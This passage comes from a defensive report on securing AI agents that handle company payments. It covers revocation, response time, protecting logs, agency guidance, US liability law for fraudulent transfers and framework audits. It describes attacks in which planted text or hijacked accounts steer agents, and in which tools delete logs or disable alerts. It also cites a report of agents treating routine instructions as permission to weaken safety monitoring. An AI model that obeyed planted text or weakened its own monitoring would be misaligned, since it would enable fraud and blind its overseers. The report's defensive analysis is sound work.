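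VERA assumes that every surviving delegation is honest. An attacker with the controller's account could have created a second delegation, for example by authorising the finance agent through another tool, and the rule would preserve it. After a hijack, the company should therefore withdraw everything the account delegated during the suspicious period, in one batch. Liu and colleagues themselves consider it appropriate to revoke all of a principal's authority when an attacker has its key. A shared agent that keeps its authority may also have the attacker's text in its memory, which a delegation graph does not record.

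Calculating the set took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Liu and colleagues leave open how to deliver the decision quickly to every service that must enforce it, and each service will continue to accept the old delegation until the decision arrives.

### Response time against attack time

The drop from days to a few hours that CERT-In found in one campaign is in line with other reports. The FBI warned in November 2026 that some intrusions using ARTEX had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That figure comes from other organisations' reports and describes fast cases rather than typical ones. The FBI also cites one security firm's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm reported a time of 72 minutes to data theft in the fastest quarter of its cases.

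These times start and end at different points, so a company cannot add them together. But they show that a four-hour response, like that of the controller's company in the earlier example, may come after the attacker has finished. The FBI says ARTEX is noisy and may well trigger alerts, but the attack moves so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate.

Response time is the time it takes to detect an attack, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Suppose an alert arrives five minutes after the first fraudulent request, the responder waits 45 minutes for a manager's permission to cut off access, and the cut-off takes another 15. In those 65 minutes, an attacker making six $50,000 payments an hour uses up the $200,000 daily limit. If the responder had permission in advance, the cut-off would come after 20 minutes and the loss would be about $100,000. Faster detection alone would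 not reduce the loss, because getting permission and cutting off access would still take an hour, long enough for the attacker to reach the limit.

The FBI now recommends that companies automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Its *Countershift 01* guide adds that automatic actions can interrupt legitimate work, so companies should begin with narrow ones they can easily reverse. An attacker might also trigger automatic actions to disrupt a company.

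For the controller's company, holding payments and suspending the tool are good candidates because both are easy to undo. If the controller reports a sign-in prompt they did not start, that could justify ending their sessions at once. The person responsible for the payment service should still decide whether to shut down the whole service, and can write down the conditions for doing so in advance and name a deputy.

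### Keeping the monitoring out of the tool's reach

An attacker who controls an AI tool with rights to delete log entries or change alert settings can use those rights to remove evidence of the attack or prevent alerts. A tool can also weaken monitoring without an attacker. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

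The company should store the logs under a separate account with its own administrator, and the tool should not be able to edit them or choose what they record. The payment system or the enforcement point should write the main entries, because a tool that writes its own can leave something out. People who direct or configure the tool should have no control over the logs either, because an attacker who takes over one of their accounts could alter the logs or change what they record. Alerts should go to someone other than the affected employee, whose mailbox may contain a rule that hides them.

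Even permission to read monitoring settings can help an attacker. The FBI describes attackers with ARTEX who listed a victim's Windows computers that lacked CrowdStrike security software, where they could work with less risk of detection.

A log can also make deletions detectable. In VERA, the log of withdrawn delegations regularly publishes a signed checkpoint with the number of entries, a fingerprint of the whole history and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. Anyone who has kept an earlier checkpoint can tell if somebody later removes or replaces an entry. Checkpoints don't reveal events that nobody recorded, so the company also needs an alert when a busy tool suddenly logs little or nothing.

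## Official guidance, legal duties and current practice

On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance on AI agents from six government agencies in five countries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors illustrate the danger of delegated rights with a hypothetical procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and checks these permissions only once, at installation. Other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which let the attacker change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

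The attacker in this example gets in through software that nobody thought important. A company that ranked its software by how important each tool's task was would have put this one near the bottom, so it makes more sense to rank software by the access rights an attacker could gain through it.

The agencies recommend limiting privileges through the measures described earlier, including narrow rights, short-lived credentials and a new access decision for each request. They also say that an agent should never change its own privileges, and should delegate privileges only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

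In the agencies' accountability example, several agents together wrongly approve a payment. One planned the work, another retrieved the information and a third acted, and nobody can work out which caused the error. The agencies want companies to decide in advance who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and to keep a single audit log of all exchanges between agents. They admit that such logs become long and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

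The agencies say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. A person should approve beforehand any high-impact action, such as deleting critical records, and requests to delete logs should wait for review. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies would accept approval by several agents, but this adds little protection if those agents all run on the same model. The agencies also recommend separating duties between agents that plan, read and act, but an attacker who has hijacked the access of an employee with authority over all three can still act without a second person's approval.

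### The advice to stay with low-risk tasks

The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but elsewhere in the same document they recommend starting with such tasks and widening an agent's access in stages. Under the stricter advice, the controller's company should not have its payment tool at all, while the looser advice might allow the tool to start by preparing drafts and later send small payments.

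One objection is that companies already rely on agents for more than this. The agencies acknowledge that agents support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, lists routing approvals, preparing financial analysis and updating records among the jobs that companies now want agents to do. Advice about which tasks to start with is of little help to a company whose agent already pays suppliers.

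Widespread use does not make the practice safe, though. The agencies advise caution because security practices, tests and standards for agents are still immature. Most of their document covers controls that an agent limited to harmless tasks would hardly need, so they evidently expect many readers to give agents riskier tasks.

They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, which deserves more attention. Paying a confirmed supplier on the 30th of each month is a fixed procedure, and ordinary payment software can do it without reading text from strangers. The controller's company could keep the agent for reading invoices and preparing drafts.

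### NIST and OWASP on delegated rights

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's for approvals, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of the Identiverse conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

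NIST plans a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. It has published a summary of the comments it received, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The first phase will cover agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it will not settle how a company should treat a supplier's agent.

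NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the user or system that operates it. It criticises the common practice of giving an agent an employee's login, because nobody can then tell whether the employee or the agent acted. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account has the same problem, and it also gets all of that account's access.

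The post argues that much of what companies need already exists, including short-lived tokens limited to one service. Standards for carrying the limits of a delegation from one agent to the next are still in development. The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, comparing it to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired employee accepts one. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. A second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

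OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The third entry, identity and privilege abuse, deals with delegated rights. It covers agents that pass their full access to a helper, keep credentials in memory where a later user can exploit them, or act on another agent's request without checking the original user's rights. It also covers permissions that were valid when a task began but not when the agent acts.

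### Whether an AI tool counts as a separate approver

Two overlapping legal duties affect who may approve a payment at a US public company. The Securities Exchange Act requires the company to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to its assets follow management's authorisation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion. Management cannot report the controls as effective if there is a reasonable possibility that they would miss a material misstatement.

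Neither law requires two human approvers. Companies have long used automated controls, such as software that matches an invoice to an order and a delivery record. An AI tool can therefore be part of a company's controls, but the statutes contain no test for when it counts as a separate approver. The sensible questions are which errors and frauds the tool would catch, and who could change or instruct it. The controller's tool is weak on both counts because it relies on a supplier record the controller can edit and follows the controller's instructions.

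A 2018 investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows how a second approval can fail to prevent fraud. The SEC examined nine public companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total after fraudsters posing as executives or suppliers emailed their staff. At one company, the employee who received the fake emails bypassed the two-approver rule by telling unqualified subordinates to sign off on the transfers. The subordinates were separate people, but they approved what the requester told them to, much as the controller's AI tool would. The SEC brought no charges against the nine companies and warned others to reconsider their controls in light of such frauds.

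An AI approver is also harder to audit than matching software. US auditing standards let an auditor rely partly on earlier tests of a fully automated check if the company controls access to the program and changes to it. This makes sense for software that gives the same result every time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical, so a test from last year is weaker evidence of how an AI approver will behave, especially if its supplier has since updated the model. A fixed rule outside the model, such as a ban on paying unconfirmed accounts, is much easier to test.

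The auditor will also want evidence that the control worked before the money moved. In Sure's example, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but cannot send it without the required approval. A log shows that the payment happened, but to show that the control worked, the company would also need a record of the authority, policy and approval that applied at the time, and ideally of payments that the system held or refused.

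Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a weak AI approver matters more at a small company than at a large one. With a limit of $200,000 a day, an attacker who stayed undetected for 60 working days could take $12 million, which might be material for a small public company and trivial for a very large one. The Exchange Act duty has no materiality threshold and requires the level of assurance that prudent officials would want in running their own affairs.

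That duty may not reach every privileged AI tool. In 2024 a federal court held that it concerns financial accounting, and rejected the SEC's attempt to apply it to the general cybersecurity controls of the software company SolarWinds. A tool that approves payments falls well within the duty, but it is less certain that a help-desk agent that resets passwords does, even though an attacker could use that agent to take over the finance manager's account.

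### Who bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer

If a company's bank sends money to a fraudster, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually determines which of them bears the loss. Every US state has enacted it. It covers business transfers such as wires, and leaves most consumer payments to a federal law. The rules work in this order:

1. If the company authorised the payment order, the company bears the loss, even if a fraudster deceived the employee who sent it.
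2. If the company did not authorise the order, the bank must normally refund the money.
3. The loss moves to the company if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions restricting the company's orders.
4. The loss moves back to the bank if the company proves that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got in through its systems or obtained the means to do so from a source it controlled. It does not matter whether the company was careless.

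An attacker who hijacks the controller's account has gained access through the company's systems, so the fourth rule will rarely help the company. The company will usually bear the loss unless the bank made a mistake or the security procedure was inadequate.

*Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) shows how much the procedure for approving transfers matters. Criminals used malware to send $440,000 from a title company's account. The bank had offered a procedure in which one user enters a transfer and another approves it, but the company had declined it in writing. A federal appeals court left the company with the loss.

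In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica* (2011), an Experi-Metal employee fell for a phishing email, and criminals sent 93 transfers in less than seven hours. The bank had to cover a loss of about $560,000 because, although its procedure was commercially reasonable, the court found that it had not proved it acted in good faith. One factor was that the company had rarely sent wires before. A company whose AI tool sends dozens of payments a day would have a weaker argument that its bank should have noticed the fraud.

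Article 4A dates from 1989 and has no rule for orders that an AI tool sends. US laws on electronic contracts recognise deals made by "electronic agents" but exclude transfers under Article 4A. Agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, an order from the tool is the company's own order, but it is unclear whether this still holds when an attacker directs the tool.

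The table applies the rules to a fraudulent order for $48,000. The entries for the AI tool are inferences from the wording of the law.

| How the order came about | Bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure | Bank failed to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster deceived an employee who was authorised to pay | Company bears the loss | Company usually bears the loss |
| An attacker used the controller's stolen bank login | Company bears the loss | Bank bears the loss |
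| Planted text misled the AI tool | Company probably bears the loss | Unsettled |
| An attacker directed the AI tool through the controller's account | Company probably bears the loss | Unsettled |

The uncertainty therefore matters mainly when the bank has made a mistake. If a court compares the misled tool to a deceived employee, the order counts as authorised and the bank's mistake may not matter. If it compares the tool to a stolen login, the bank has to refund the money. The fourth rule raises a similar problem, because it refers to a "person" who caused the order. The attacker who planted the text is a person, unlike the tool, but a court would have to decide whether planting it amounts to gaining access to the company's payment systems.

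A company can reduce its exposure without waiting for an answer by giving the bank written instructions that limit the tool's orders to confirmed accounts and a daily total. If the bank agrees to these limits and then accepts an unauthorised order that breaks them, it cannot use the third rule to pass on the loss. Because the bank holds the limits, an attacker inside the company's systems cannot easily change them.

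The company should also check whose bank login the tool uses. If the bank requires two approvals and the tool holds both logins, one hijacked account is enough to commit fraud. The bank will see its procedure followed correctly, and the company will probably bear the loss.

### How far practice is from the guidance

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared widely used agent software with eight security requirements. By their standard, an agent should be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker fully controls its model. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They also rated nine existing standards for identity and delegation.

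| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen by default | MCP specification | Best rating among nine standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every right leads back to a human grant | None | Partial | Full |
| Rights only narrow as agents delegate | None | None | Full |
| Tokens work only for their rightful holder | None | Partial | Full |
| Credentials expire quickly | None | Full | Full |
| Keys change automatically | None | Partial or none | Full |
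| Revocation reaches every checkpoint promptly | None | Partial or none | Partial |
| Records are complete and reveal tampering | None | Partial or none | Partial |
| Decisions happen outside the model | None | Partial | Full |

"Partial or none" in the table means that Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP different ratings in two places, which suggests that the ratings involve considerable judgement. Surapani and colleagues also found in their survey that MCP does not narrow rights, but they rated its enforcement more highly.

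The three frameworks are not presented as authorisation systems, and companies can add their own controls. The ratings therefore describe the frameworks without those additions, not the systems companies actually run. A separate audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite also found that LangGraph and the related LangChain do not recheck each action by default.

The last column suggests that companies could meet most of the requirements by combining standards, although Dantuluri and Sundi found no agreed way to combine them when one agent delegates to another. Revocation and records would still be inadequate, and a company needs these most once it discovers that an attacker has the controller's account.

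Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product for controlling agents, tested their own design, which combines several of the standards. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could reach all of them. With their design, it could reach an average of 1.5. They acknowledge that the difference depends on the size of the simulated company. The test did not use a live model. The design also assumes that the human user's grant is legitimate, so a hijacked controller could still delegate everything it is allowed to delegate.

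Surveys give some idea of current practice, though vendors paid for the two most relevant ones. The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity, but only 36% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey, which Aembit sponsored, provided one.

The agencies also want companies to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent that is not on it. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in April 2026, had unknown AI agents in their systems, and that 65% had had an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. TechInformed does not give the number of respondents or define an incident, which could be anything from a failed task to a theft. A company with one unknown agent would also count toward the 82% the same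 as a company with hundreds.

TechInformed also cites a Gartner forecast that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast does not measure how many companies let an AI tool approve or send payments, because it counts applications, and many of their agents may only search or draft.

Even so, if roughly 82% of companies have agents they don't know about, many will struggle to follow the rest of the guidance, because they cannot narrow the rights of an unknown agent or revoke its tokens. At a public company, management also cannot properly assess controls over payments without knowing which programs can make them.
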